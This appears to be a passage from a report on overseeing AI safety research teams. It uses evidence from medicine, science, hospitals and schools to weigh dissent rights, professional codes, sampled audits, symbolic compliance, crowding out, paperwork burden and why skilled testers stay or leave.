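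About three quarters of the doctors in hospitals and medical schools who knew of a case reported it, compared with 44 per cent of those who practised alone or with one partner. Hospitals may have had clearer channels for reports, or their doctors may have depended less on the colleague. Either explanation would favour giving a safety team a way to report to someone outside the team. Graduates of foreign medical schools reported less often than US graduates, at 45 per cent compared with 73 per cent. The reason is unclear from the survey, but an overseer should not assume that newcomers feel as free to speak as established members do.

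These figures depend on what doctors remembered and were willing to admit, and they leave out anyone who failed to recognise incompetence. NEJM Clinician also objected that incompetence is often a matter of degree and that a doctor who hesitates may have good reason. This applies even more to safety research, where competent people disagree about what a good test is. The editorial published with the survey, quoted in Newswise (2010), treated self-regulation as imperfect but worth strengthening through education and better protection for whistleblowers.

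Scientists have a similar gap between ideals and conduct. *Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007) surveyed 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Most subscribed to the traditional norms of science, such as openness and disinterestedness. But on average they thought other scientists' typical behaviour was closer to the opposite, such as secrecy and self-interest. Scientists in competitive fields reported more of this behaviour. That is a bad sign for AI, where labs race to release models.

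The scientists were describing other people, however, and may have been too pessimistic. The *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* found that researchers underestimated how many of their colleagues reported having posted data or code online. This pessimism can do harm, because someone who thinks everyone else cuts corners has less reason not to. A lab could correct the impression by publishing how often its teams share raw results with reviewers, provided the figure is high.

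### The right to refuse or dissent

A researcher who cannot refuse an instruction lacks professional independence when it matters most. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen engineers took their objections to the cheating software only to managers, not to the authorities. A right to object is therefore of little use if the objection goes no further than the person who gave the order.

In a safety team, the right could let a researcher decline to run an experiment she considers unsafe or to sign a report she considers misleading, without losing pay or position. It could also let her attach a written dissent to a finding, which the team must pass on unedited to whoever decides on release. Someone outside her chain of command should answer the dissent in writing within a fixed time, since some doctors stayed silent because they expected nothing to happen. The right should guarantee that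 the people who approve a launch have read her reasons, but it should not by itself allow her to stop the launch.

Even this narrower right has drawbacks. Some objections will be mistaken, and answering them takes time in the weeks before a launch, when people are busiest. Managers may also find that nobody will run an experiment the lab needs. If that happens often, the lab should ask whether it has hired the wrong people or proposed the wrong experiments.

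A team that makes dozens of close judgements a year should produce a few dissents, and an overseer who sees none should interview researchers privately. It also helps to track what happens to dissenters, because their colleagues will notice if most of them have left or moved to less important work a year later. Labs should want researchers to object through dissents rather than by resigning in protest or making disclosures under whistleblower law.

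### What AI safety researchers expect of one another

The safety field took many of its habits from AI research, where scientists normally publish their code and models so that others can check them. The safety field's most distinctive norm is an exception to this openness. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, is based on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021 and covers three attempts to change how AI researchers share their work. In the first, OpenAI was concerned about misuse of its language model GPT-2 and released it in stages, from less to more capable versions.

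Staged release depended on other people's restraint. An undergraduate reproduced GPT-2, and Shevlane recounts how others eventually did too. With the next model, GPT-3, OpenAI gave outsiders access through a platform it controlled. They could use the model without having a copy, so the company no longer had to rely on every researcher following a norm of caution.

AI conferences introduced ethics requirements for papers to try to make concern about harm part of publication. Reviewers were used to judging scientific merit, and authors had an incentive to avoid controversial topics when describing their work's effects on society. Shevlane concluded that the existing scientific field was an insecure foundation for such schemes. A safety team that relies on conference review should therefore expect it to catch bad experiments more reliably than dangerous disclosures.

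Some evaluators now put their norms in writing. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out the practices of Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome of its work, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in such an organisation take no part in evaluating it. New projects start at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share more has to justify it.

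Few AI labs could apply the rule on financial interests to their own safety teams, because researchers who hold equity in their employer would have to withdraw from testing its models. This is a reason for outsiders to repeat the most important tests. But Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, generally asks the organisations that commission its work to pay a fair market price, so it still has a reason to want their repeat business. It is seeking formal certification for its information security, which involves outside auditors, but its promise to communicate findings truthfully depends mainly on its staff and reputation.

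Other norms are shared across companies. Safety researchers have worked towards a common standard of monitorability, and staff at several labs signed the petition on pacing AI development. An employer can see from shared positions like these what many of its experts believe, and will find it harder to portray a dissenter as eccentric. But signing doesn't oblige anyone to act on the position, and a signatory who later ignores it risks only embarrassment.

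The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 appealed to working norms, and the company appealed to its policies. The employer decided the outcome, regardless of who was right. If researchers may need to rely on a norm against a manager, it should be put in writing with the manager's agreement before a dispute begins.

### The case for a code or a licence

A professional code would apply wherever a researcher worked, and a licence would add a penalty that follows her to the next employer. The political philosopher Rob Reich argued for a code in *Rob Reich* (2022), an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). He compared AI with gene editing, where biomedical researchers had agreed to a moratorium on altering human embryos. When one scientist altered them anyway, journals refused his articles and conferences withdrew their invitations. Reich thought almost nobody could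 name an AI scientist who had lost their standing in this way because of a model they built. He also argued that a single company's code achieves little, since the bad practice can continue elsewhere.

The gene-editing case shows that scientists can enforce a shared norm and that their power to do so is limited. Other scientists penalized the researcher heavily, but only after the experiment, and the Chinese government also imprisoned him. His colleagues could not have acted if he had kept the work secret, as employees of AI labs usually must.

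A licence could give a researcher more power to refuse an executive's request. "I would lose my licence" is easier to say than "I think this is wrong", and the executive knows that any licensed replacement would face the same penalty. According to *Same same but different*, an article on professionalism and ethics, Freidson regarded both monopoly and self-government as necessary to a profession. On this view, AI safety research cannot have full professional control while employers can hire anyone to do it.

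The main objection to licensing is that the field has little settled knowledge to examine people on, and a licensing board might lock in the methods in use when it was founded. It would also shut out some of the newcomers a young field depends on. Its members would probably come from the same circle of friends and former colleagues whose closeness already weakens scrutiny. Licensing also wouldn't ensure that people report problems, since a licence matters only once somebody has complained, and licensed doctors still left a third of known cases unreported.

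A code with a complaints panel avoids some of these problems. The panel could include people from outside the field, hear evidence in confidence, and rule on whether a researcher had concealed or misrepresented a result. Such a ruling requires less agreement about method than judging competence does. The panel would need labs' permission to see internal records, and a lab with something to hide would be the least willing to give it.

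Funding is another means of control. In a pilot scheme, Stanford HAI required grant applicants to put their projects through an ethics review by people from several disciplines before receiving funding. An AI lab could require the same kind of review before granting computing time for hazardous experiments. That would give reviewers real power over the work without anyone having to decide who may call themselves a safety researcher. Licensing would become more plausible if testers came to agree on what counts as a competent test. A licence could then cover only those who sign the capability reports on which a release depends.

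## Setting up compliance checks

Compliance checks suit tasks whose steps or results an overseer can observe, such as restricting access to model weights and logging test runs. To set one up, a lab writes a rule, names the record that shows whether people followed the rule, chooses a checker, decides how many records to check, sets the consequence of a violation and allows researchers to appeal. These decisions depend on one another. For example, a precise rule is of little use if the checker cannot recognise a violation.

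### From the rule to the appeal

The rule has to be specific enough for someone outside the team to apply. A checker given "Document test runs properly" has to guess what counts as proper. A much better rule is "Whoever starts a capability test on an unreleased model saves its settings and raw output in the team's archive by the end of the next working day." Even this rule needs a definition of a capability test, or the checker will report every job that crashed in its first minute. The lab can test a draft rule by asking two people to judge separately which of the same twenty past cases broke it. If they disagree about five, researchers and checkers will probably disagree about many real cases too.

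The best record is one that the work produces anyway, because it takes no extra time and is hard to tidy up afterwards. A computing cluster, for example, can automatically list each job with its start time, user and model. A form that researchers fill in at the end of the month contains only what they remember and are willing to write down. A checker can also use the cluster's list to find runs that somebody left out of the team's archive, by picking jobs from the list and looking for each one in the archive. Picking records from the archive itself can reveal badly documented runs but not missing ones.

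The checker needs enough independence to report a violation, enough knowledge to recognise one and enough time to look. Finding all three in one person is hard. A close colleague understands the work but may be a friend, while an auditor from the finance department is independent but may not notice that a test was too easy. The lab can split the job between an operations specialist, who compares the two lists, and a researcher from another team, who reads a few of the files in full. Neither should report to the executive who wants the launch.

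The checker should pick records at random after the researchers have finished the work, so that nobody can prepare the ones he will see. He should also take extra records from the busiest weeks, because people follow rules less consistently when they are tired. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* describes a study of more than 4,000 caregivers in 35 hospitals. They washed their hands 43 per cent of the time when entering a room at the start of a 12-hour shift, and 35 per cent of the time by the end.

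The lab should decide the consequences of breaking a rule before anyone breaks it. Otherwise the consequences will depend on who the person is and how close the launch is. A researcher who forgets a log entry might have two days to complete it. After her third omission in three months, her manager would have to find out why. If she deliberately left out an unwelcome result, she would face discipline. Managers need consequences too. If the checker reports the same fault three times and nothing changes, his next report should go to someone above the manager who ignored it.

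A researcher should be able to appeal a finding that she broke a rule, because she may have had a good reason or the checker may have misread the record. Someone other than the checker and the researcher's manager should hear the appeal and answer it in writing within, say, five working days. She should keep to a rule on containing experiments until she wins, because a mistake could be irreversible, but she can wait for the decision before redoing a week of paperwork, which may prove unnecessary. If several people win appeals against the same rule, the lab should rewrite it.

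### Four kinds of check

A lab can check work before it starts, while it is happening or afterwards. The table compares four common ways to do so.

| Kind of check | Main cost | What it can miss | Possible use in a safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval: someone must agree before the work starts | Delay, and an expert's time for every request | Later changes to the plan; work that nobody submitted | Hazardous experiments |
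| Two-person sign-off: a second person must confirm an action | Two qualified people for every action | Mistakes that both people make; signatures out of courtesy | Copying model weights |
| Sampled audit: a checker reads some of the records afterwards | The checker's time, which grows with the sample | Rare violations; the harm may already have happened | Records of test runs |
| Continuous logging: a system records every action | High at first, then low for each record | Reasons, quality and anything outside the system | Access to unreleased models |

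Of these checks, only prior approval makes researchers wait for permission to begin. If a team proposes 30 experiments a month and each takes an hour to review, the approver spends most of a working week each month on reviews. A three-day wait for each experiment adds up to 90 days, although researchers can do other work in the meantime. The lab can save much of this time by requiring approval only for experiments that could cause serious harm.

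Two-person sign-off works well only if the second person checks the work. Suppose each reviewer notices 70 per cent of mistakes. If they check independently, 9 per cent of mistakes get past both of them (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer trusts the first and signs without reading, 30 per cent get through. The lab can make the second check more independent by asking the second reviewer to write down her own conclusion before she sees her colleague's.

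Hospitals use both inspector visits and continuous logging to measure how often staff clean their hands, and some have compared the two. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* covers four years in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. When human observers and an electronic system monitored the unit together, the observers recorded 65 per cent compliance and the system recorded 71 per cent. When the system monitored alone, it recorded 40 per cent. Night shifts may explain part of the gap, since the system ran around the clock. But a hospital in Jaipur found a similar gap when its observers and cameras each monitored staff for the same length of time. According to *Video Surveillance of Hand Hygiene*, observers there recorded 67 per cent compliance in March 2018, and the cameras recorded 20 per cent. By August the figures were 81 and 47 per cent.

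An inspector who visits in person therefore learns mainly how people behave in front of an inspector. An audit of saved records avoids this problem if researchers cannot predict which records the auditor will open. Continuous logging also avoids it but gives little context. *Changes in Alcohol-Based Handrub Usage Among Hospital Staff* points out that electronic systems may not capture the technique or timing of hand cleaning. Similarly, a safety team's log may show that a researcher ran a test 200 times but not whether she gave the model adequate tools.

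### How many records to check

Suppose a share p of all records break the rule, and the checker recognises a violation with probability d when he reads one. A record that he picks at random then leads to a finding with probability pd. The chance that it leads to nothing is 1 − pd, and the chance that n records all lead to nothing is (1 − pd)ⁿ. His chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

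1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of records are bad, a checker who recognises every bad record needs to check 59 records for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad one. A checker who recognises only one in five bad records needs to check 299. The table gives the number of records needed for the same chance in other cases.

| Share of bad records (p) | Recognises all (d = 1) | Recognises half (d = 0.5) | Recognises one in five (d = 0.2) |
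|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 | 74 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |

When pd is small, dividing 3 by pd gives roughly the right number.

Using a checker without expertise may save less time than expected. Suppose a clerk takes 10 minutes over each record and recognises one violation in five, while an expert takes 45 minutes and recognises nine in ten. If 5 per cent of records contain a violation, the clerk has to read 299 records for a 95 per cent chance of recognising at least one, and the expert has to read 66, so both need about 50 hours. The expert's hours are more expensive and take her away from research, but the clerk has to ask the team for more than four times as many files.

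The formula also overestimates the clerk's chance of finding a violation, because it treats every violation as a new chance to notice something. Someone who does not know that a capability test needs good tools will overlook their absence every time. Checking more records helps only if the clerk can recognise the violations in them. Suppose a team is breaking a rule in one of five equally likely ways, and the clerk can recognise only one of them. His chance of finding the violation is at most 20 per cent, even if he reads every record.

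How much an overseer can infer from a clean audit depends on the checker. If 5 per cent of records are bad, a perfect checker who reads 59 has a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing, while the clerk has a 55 per cent chance, even under the formula's generous assumption. An auditor's report should therefore give an estimate of d along with the number of records checked. The lab can estimate d by adding records with known faults to the pile, with the team's knowledge, and counting how many the checker finds. If he finds 4 out of 20, the lab should train him or give him a question he can answer, such as whether a file exists.

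Small teams need somewhat smaller samples. The formula assumes there are so many records that removing one barely changes the proportion of bad ones. If a team has only 100 records and 5 are bad, a checker who never misses a bad record needs to sample 45, rather than the 59 the formula gives, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Sampling is a poor way to catch a single serious act. If only one of 1,000 records shows that someone copied the model weights, a checker who never misses anything has to read 950 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. For such acts the lab needs a check that applies every time, such as a second person's approval or an automatic alert. Sampling suits common faults, such as incomplete logs. When checkers find one of these faults, they should draw a larger sample, because a single finding gives little idea of how widespread the fault is.

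### Whether checks change conduct

Monitoring can change what people do, at least while it lasts. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) covers staff in 71 hospital units, over up to three and a half years, whose radio badges recorded when they used a hand-sanitiser dispenser. The units started monitoring at different times, so Staats and colleagues could separate its effect from general trends in hand hygiene.

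Compliance rose sharply when monitoring began. According to UCLA Anderson Review, staff used the dispensers 28.4 times a day per bed in the 17 days before monitoring and 46 times at its launch, while workers without badges did not change their behavior. Use kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. Three years after the launch, it had returned to its first-month level, still well above the level before monitoring. Nine units stopped monitoring individuals during the study, and their compliance fell below where it had started.

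Units where staff already followed the rule more often gained more from monitoring. This suggests that checks work better where colleagues already believe in the rule, which is encouraging for a lab that combines checks with professional control. It also means that checks are a weak substitute for that belief.

Complying with a rule does not guarantee a better result, however, as the history of surgical checklists warns us. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that in hospitals that had introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist for operations, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications from 11 to 7 per cent, as Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) recount in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. Many hospitals quickly adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly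 how often they used one.

Urbach and colleagues compared operations at 101 Ontario hospitals over three months before and three months after each hospital introduced a checklist. Each period included more than 100,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71 per cent before and 0.65 per cent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The complication rate hardly changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

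The checklists may still have been useful. If the fall in the death rate was real, about 64 fewer patients died in the later period. The estimated odds of death after the change were 0.91 times the odds before (95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), so a reduction in the odds of up to a fifth remains plausible. A reduction as large as the one in the 2009 study is not plausible, although the patients in that study had a higher death rate to begin with.

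Urbach suggested in HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed* that the mandate might be the problem, since hospitals that develop a checklist on their own are more motivated. His data offer little support for this, because hospitals that adopted a checklist early, which he and his colleagues assumed were more enthusiastic, did no better than late adopters. But the date of adoption is a crude measure of enthusiasm, and some early adopters may have been anticipating the mandate.

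Training may matter more. In Urbach and colleagues' review, the only studies with effects as large as those found in 2009 had combined the checklist with team training or used a broader safety system with several checklists. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals had run some educational programme or special intervention, but that can mean only a briefing on the new form, without practice as a team. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* adds that the 2009 hospitals improved without completing every item, and that people still debate whether the list or a change in culture made the difference. A safety team that introduces a sandbox checklist should therefore rehearse an experiment with it, and measure both whether people complete it and whether fewer sandboxes have faults.

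### Records without the work

In the first half of 2013, almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations, and the lowest figure was 91.6 per cent. These figures are suspiciously good for busy hospitals, and The Hospitalist ran an article headlined *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The figures date from more than two years after the operations that Urbach and colleagues compared, so they do not explain the disappointing death rates.

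Ontario's reported figures for surgical checklist use may be an example of symbolic compliance, in which records satisfy a check while the work itself stays the same. The province's arrangements made this easy because hospitals reported on themselves. Each hospital typically chose a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, who decided whether the surgical team had completed the checklist. The hospital then reported its figure, and the ministry published it. A hospital that honestly reported 80 per cent would have looked worse than a neighbour that counted every ticked form, even if its own surgeons and nurses had used the list more carefully.

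The same thing can happen to a containment check in an AI lab. At first, a researcher tests all twelve items on the sandbox checklist. After fifty experiments without a fault, she expects every item to pass and ticks the boxes without testing them. Her manager sees complete forms and reports full compliance to the board. Nobody meant to deceive the board, but it now wrongly believes that someone tests each sandbox.

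An overseer can look for signs of this without understanding the experiments. A researcher who completes twelve items in forty seconds has not tested them, and a reviewer who approves a 60-page report four minutes after it arrives has not read it. The overseer can also compare the form with an independent record, such as the network log that shows whether anyone tried to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. A colleague could occasionally leave a harmless fault in a sandbox to see whether anyone using the checklist finds it.

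The lab should also take care not to reward false records. If a missing entry and a false one have the same consequence, a researcher who forgot a step has a reason to pretend she did it. The lab should treat an honest gap lightly and a false entry severely. It should also avoid ranking teams by compliance rate, because the easiest way to rise in such a ranking is to tick more boxes.

### What checks do to effort

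Checks can weaken people's own reasons for working well, an effect economists call crowding out. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, looked for it in a game between a principal, who benefits from the work, and an agent, who does it. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) describe one version of the game in *The Hidden Costs of Control: An Unsuccessful Replication Study*. The agent has 120 units of experimental money and decides how many to give up, and the principal receives two units for each one. Before the agent decides, the principal can force a minimum transfer of 10 units.

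Most agents in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment gave less when the principal set a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. But a minimum also makes agents give something when they would otherwise give nothing. Suppose generous agents respond by giving 5 units less, while selfish agents give 10 instead of zero. The minimum then raises the total only if more than a third of the agents are selfish. A lab that has hired people for their commitment may have far fewer, so a crude minimum could lose more than it gains.

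However, the size of the loss is uncertain. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer also found that control had hidden costs, but they called their replication unsuccessful. A simple game whose original result was only partly reproduced is a poor basis for predicting how large the effect would be in an AI lab.

How the principal imposes control also matters. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports an experiment in which control had hidden costs even when the principal and the agent stood to gain from the same outcome, but impersonal rules reduced those costs. A safety team can apply this by choosing logs for audit at random, which gives a researcher less reason to feel insulted than if a manager picked her logs because he doubted her.

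Some people cheat when nobody is watching. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied the monitoring of employees at a telephone call centre to test the "rational cheater" model, in which people shirk whenever they gain more than they lose by it. A significant fraction of the employees cheated more when they were monitored less, as the model predicts, but others did not fit it. A lab cannot easily tell in advance which of its researchers the model would fit, so it has reason to keep some checks even in a team that deserves trust.

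Research reviews do not suggest that more electronic monitoring generally makes people work better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found no gain in performance from monitoring that had no explicit purpose. Workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was transparent and less invasive. König's 2025 review found little evidence that electronic surveillance improves performance, according to Scientific American. The hand-hygiene results do not contradict these findings, because the hospitals had a specific purpose and counting whether someone used a dispenser is much easier than measuring how well they do a complex job.

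Those results are often cited as a case of crowding out, because compliance fell below its starting level after monitoring ended. Dai suggested this explanation in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. She said fear of penalties may have replaced the caregivers' own motivation, so that little of either remained when monitoring stopped, but she added that the data could not test this. Staff may also have concluded that managers no longer cared about hand hygiene. Only nine units stopped monitoring, perhaps because things were already going badly there.

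The units with the strongest norms gained the most from monitoring. This seems to contradict a simple theory of crowding out, which predicts that monitoring would harm these units most because they had the most motivation to lose. Perhaps their staff saw the badges as support for something they already wanted to do.

Crowding out is therefore most likely when people already do more than the rule demands and a manager singles them out for control. It is less likely when a rule applies to everyone, has a clear purpose and covers work that nobody was doing out of enthusiasm. Few safety researchers enjoy updating access lists, so checking those lists puts little motivation at risk. A manager would risk much more by counting the hours each researcher spends looking for mistakes in her own tests.

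### The time that checks take

Requirements that each seem reasonable can together take up a large part of the working week. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US research institutions and federal agencies, has repeatedly surveyed federally funded university researchers about their workload. In the first two surveys, researchers reported that 42.3 per cent of their research time went to administrative requirements, according to the National Academies. Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU, 2020) reported a figure of 44.6 per cent for its own researchers in a later survey. A safety researcher who lost 42.3 per cent of a 40-hour week would have about 23 hours left for research.

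These figures probably exaggerate what an AI lab should expect. They include all the administrative work that a federal grant involves, most of which a lab's own staff do not have. They are also the researchers' own estimates, and response rates were low. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) reports that 6,081 of the 23,325 people who were sent the first survey answered it, or 26 per cent. The Federal Demonstration Partnership's 2012 survey had the same response rate. People with the most paperwork may have been more likely to respond because they wanted to complain about it, or less likely because they were too busy.

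A lab can calculate how much time a rule will take before introducing it. If researchers start 50 test runs a week and need 12 minutes to document each one, the rule takes 10 hours a week, or a quarter of one person's time. If the cluster records the settings automatically and the researcher adds only a sentence on why she ran the test, each entry might take 2 minutes, which would reduce the total to 1 hour 40 minutes. The lab should also include the checker's hours and the time researchers spend answering his questions.

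The lab can then weigh this burden against what the check finds. If a competent checker has found nothing for a year, people may be following the rule because of the check, or they may follow it anyway. To find out, the lab could halve the sample for three months instead of abolishing the check, and see whether violations increase. It should tell the team that the rule still applies, since staff might otherwise take the smaller sample as a sign that managers have lost interest.

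## When skilled staff stay and when they leave

A researcher who thinks a rule is pointless can obey it, argue against it or find another job. Few people know how to test AI models well, and several labs want to hire them, so an overseer has to consider which controls would make them leave. People leave mainly because rules stop them from doing good work or because their employer has broken the norms that attracted them to the job, for example by launching a model before anyone has tested it properly.

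A staff list shows that testers left but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. A lab should drop some rules if it is losing testers because of paperwork, but it may need additional rules that bind executives if testers are leaving because executives ignore test results.

Either way, the researcher may suffer role conflict, the strain on a person whose profession and employer demand incompatible things. For example, her profession might expect her to keep looking for a model's best performance while her employer wants ten finished tests a month.

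### Who leaves first

It is natural to fear that the most committed people will go first. They sometimes do, but commitment alone should make people slower to leave. Suppose a researcher stays as long as

w + m × a ≥ o

where w is her pay, m is what it would be worth to her to contribute fully to safety, a is the fraction of that contribution she can make now, and o is the value of her best outside offer. Two researchers each earn 100. A full contribution is worth 10 to one of them and 50 to the other.

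| Situation | Less committed (m = 10) | More committed (m = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Both contribute fully (a = 1); both have offers of 105 | 110, stays | 150, stays |
| Rules cut their contribution to a fifth (a = 0.2); both have offers of 105 | 102, leaves | 110, stays |
| Same rules, but the less committed researcher's best offer is 101 and the other's is 140 | 102, stays | 110, leaves |
| Both think their work now does harm (a = −0.2); both have offers of 95 | 98, stays | 90, leaves |

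The numbers are arbitrary, but the order in which people leave is informative. When pay and offers are equal, obstructive rules drive out the less committed researcher first, because the committed one still gets more from the work that remains. The committed researcher leaves first if she gave up better pay to join, which is likely, since people who care about a mission will accept less pay to work on it. She also leaves first if she comes to think that her work does harm, perhaps because her reports reassure the public about a product she considers unsafe. An employer that breaks its own norms can therefore lose its most committed staff even if they have no better offers than their colleagues. The most employable people have the highest o, so they tend to leave early on both routes.

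Cobb County Courier's *Civil servant exodus* recounts the economist Albert Hirschman's argument, from his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, that loyal people put off leaving and press for improvement first. Later research on industries from journalism to mining suggests that even the most loyal may leave once they feel they have no way to dissent or influence the group's direction. A process for written dissent, set up to protect a lab's test results, may therefore also help the lab keep its testers. If a researcher who used to object often has gone quiet, her manager should find out whether she now agrees or has given up.

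### What written rules do to professionals

Many studies have examined how employees feel about formalisation, the extent to which written rules and procedures govern their work, and the findings conflict. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) reviews many of these studies, including several on professionals.

Organ and Greene's 1981 study of technical professionals is the most useful here because it measured a benefit and a harm of formalisation separately. People in more formalised jobs reported more role conflict but less role ambiguity, meaning less doubt about what the job required of them. The lower ambiguity outweighed the higher conflict, so on balance they felt less alienated from their work. In 1986 Podsakoff, Williams and Todor repeated the study with a broader sample of professionals and a sample of non-professionals. In both groups, formalisation was associated with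 less conflict as well as less ambiguity.

Senatra's 1980 study of auditors found that formalisation reduced their role conflict even more than their role ambiguity. This makes sense because an auditor can point to a written rule when a client presses for a more favourable opinion, just as a safety researcher can when an executive pressures her.

Other studies in the review support the opposite conclusion. Rousseau (1978) found that people in the more formalised departments of an electronics firm and a radio station reported more stress and were more inclined to leave. A 1991 study found that social service workers were less satisfied where their work was more formalised, but a 1992 study found that physicians were more satisfied.

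Adler and Borys thought researchers had measured how many rules people faced but neglected what kind of rules they were. They also considered the older theory that formal rules suit routine tasks and frustrate people whose work keeps changing, but found it hard to test because few studies had controlled for how routine the work was. If the theory is right, a safety researcher might welcome a procedure for logging her runs but resent one for inventing new tests.

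All these results are correlations, and most concern how people feel. Surveys of current staff also miss anyone who has already left, so if a strict rule drives out everyone who hates it, those who remain will say they are content.

In *The Role of Professional Control in the Management of Complex Organizations*, Abernethy and Stoelwinder (1995) studied how different types of control affect different professionals, and who suffers under them. They gave a questionnaire to 100 doctors and nurses who managed units in a large Australian teaching hospital, and 91 returned usable answers. Each manager chose one of three descriptions of their superior, as someone who monitored their decisions and actions, set targets and left the method to them, or relied on their professionalism. Other questions measured the managers' professional orientation, for example by asking whether they would rather have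 the respect of specialists elsewhere or of people in the hospital.

When managers were held to targets, those with a stronger professional orientation reported more role conflict. Professional orientation made almost no difference to role conflict when the superior relied on the managers' professionalism. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.08, two-tailed), although Abernethy and Stoelwinder argued for a one-tailed test because they had predicted the direction.

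Their regression coefficients can be used to predict role conflict, scored from 8 to 56, for different kinds of managers. Under reliance on professionalism, the predicted score is about 27 both for a manager whose professional orientation was one standard deviation above the average and for one whose orientation was one standard deviation below. Under targets, it is about 30 for the first manager and 20 for the second. Targets were associated with more role conflict only among the most professionally minded managers, and the others seem to have found them a relief. If the same is true in a safety team, a monthly target for finished tests could make the job more comfortable for the people least attached to professional standards and less comfortable for those most attached to them.

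Abernethy and Stoelwinder were surprised to find that close supervision did not have the same effect. Monitoring managers' decisions and actions raised role conflict no more than relying on their professionalism did, whatever their orientation. They suggested that the managers saw supervision as part of the profession's control over itself, because every superior in the sample was a fellow professional. A lab could easily test this idea by having an experienced tester, rather than an administrator, ask the difficult questions about a test.

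Managers with more role conflict were less satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of −0.51) and rated their own units' performance lower (−0.44). Both figures come from a single questionnaire, so a manager in a bad mood may have given more negative answers to every question. Independent ratings would have helped, but the hospital's directors of medicine and nursing said they could not distinguish the performance of all the units. The study did not record who left, so it does not show whether strain led managers to leave. This is plausible, though, because earlier work that Abernethy and Stoelwinder cite linked role conflict to turnover.

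### Officials who joined for a mission

Many civil servants, like many safety researchers, could earn more elsewhere. American public school teachers, for example, earn about 20 per cent less than similar workers in other jobs, according to research cited in *Managing for Motivation as Public Performance Improvement Strategy* (Honig, 2022). Honig contrasts two ways to manage such people. One relies on monitoring, rewards and penalties. The other gives staff room to use their judgement, helps them use it well and lets them see the results. He regards both as simplified types and expects most workplaces to mix them.

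Honig analysed surveys of officials in five countries, with more than four million individual observations. Officials who described more supportive management were less likely to say they intended to leave, and this relationship was stronger among those who cared more about their agency's mission.

The size of the data set makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out others. An official who has already decided to leave may describe the same manager as less supportive than a contented colleague would. Some people who say they intend to leave also never do.

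In a smaller study, Honig and two social work researchers, Lena Boraggina-Ballard and Joanne Sobeck, interviewed and surveyed graduates of a competitive scholarship for people who wanted to work in child protection in Detroit. The programme had chosen them for their commitment, partly through interviews. Many found that the job consisted largely of following procedures and gave them little chance to help children, and the most committed were the most likely to leave. This fits the third row of the table above, since these graduates had accepted low pay and stressful work in order to help children. But the study covered only one programme, and child protection is stressful enough to drive people out under any management.

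The other case is a 2021 study from Brazil by Piza and colleagues, cited by Honig, in which giving teachers more autonomy cut turnover by more than 20 percentage points. Pupils also learned more, largely because fewer teachers left. The effect on actual departures is very large, and it suggests that a lab can reduce attrition, the share of staff who leave in a given period, by removing controls. That is more practical than a correlation between good managers and happy staff. But a school system with high turnover has much more room to improve than a lab that rarely loses anyone.

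Honig argues in *Be the Solution* that tight control often limits the damage the worst official can do while preventing good work by the others. In a safety team, that trade-off is worth making for access to model weights. It is harder to justify for the design of new tests, where the worst researcher mostly wastes her own time and tight control may stop the best one from finding a danger that nobody else has thought of.

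### When a check ends in a bad verdict

The strongest evidence on whether checks make people leave comes from schools. Inspectors and governments grade schools publicly, so economists can compare staff turnover at schools with different grades.

Sims (2016), in *High-Stakes Accountability and Teacher Turnover*, found that an "Inadequate" rating from Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, raised teacher turnover by 3.4 percentage points, or about two extra departures in a school with 60 teachers. An "Outstanding" rating made no difference. Sims compared changes in turnover between schools (difference-in-differences), so lasting differences between good and bad schools should not distort the result. He noted beforehand that the effect could go either way, because a bad rating may make teachers doubt themselves and want to leave, but may also make other schools less willing to hire them.

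The best teachers may be the quickest to leave a school that receives a failing grade. In *School accountability and teacher mobility*, Feng, Figlio and Sass (2018) studied teacher departures using a 2002 change in how Florida graded its schools. They did this partly by comparing schools just above and just below the cutoff between two grades, which should be alike in most other ways. Teachers were more likely to leave a school that had received an F, and the increase was larger among those who added most to their pupils' test scores. Over most of the grading scale, an unexpected grade had no effect on departures.

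*How Does School Accountability Affect Teachers?* also compared schools around the boundaries between grades, but found the opposite result in New York City. At the bottom end of the scale, a lower grade reduced turnover and attracted better new teachers, probably because principals of schools with low grades worked harder, especially the good principals, and teachers valued the improvement. The response to a bad verdict may therefore matter more than the verdict. A safety team that fails an audit might lose its best testers if executives only blame it, but keep them if its manager gets the computing time and staff to fix the problem.

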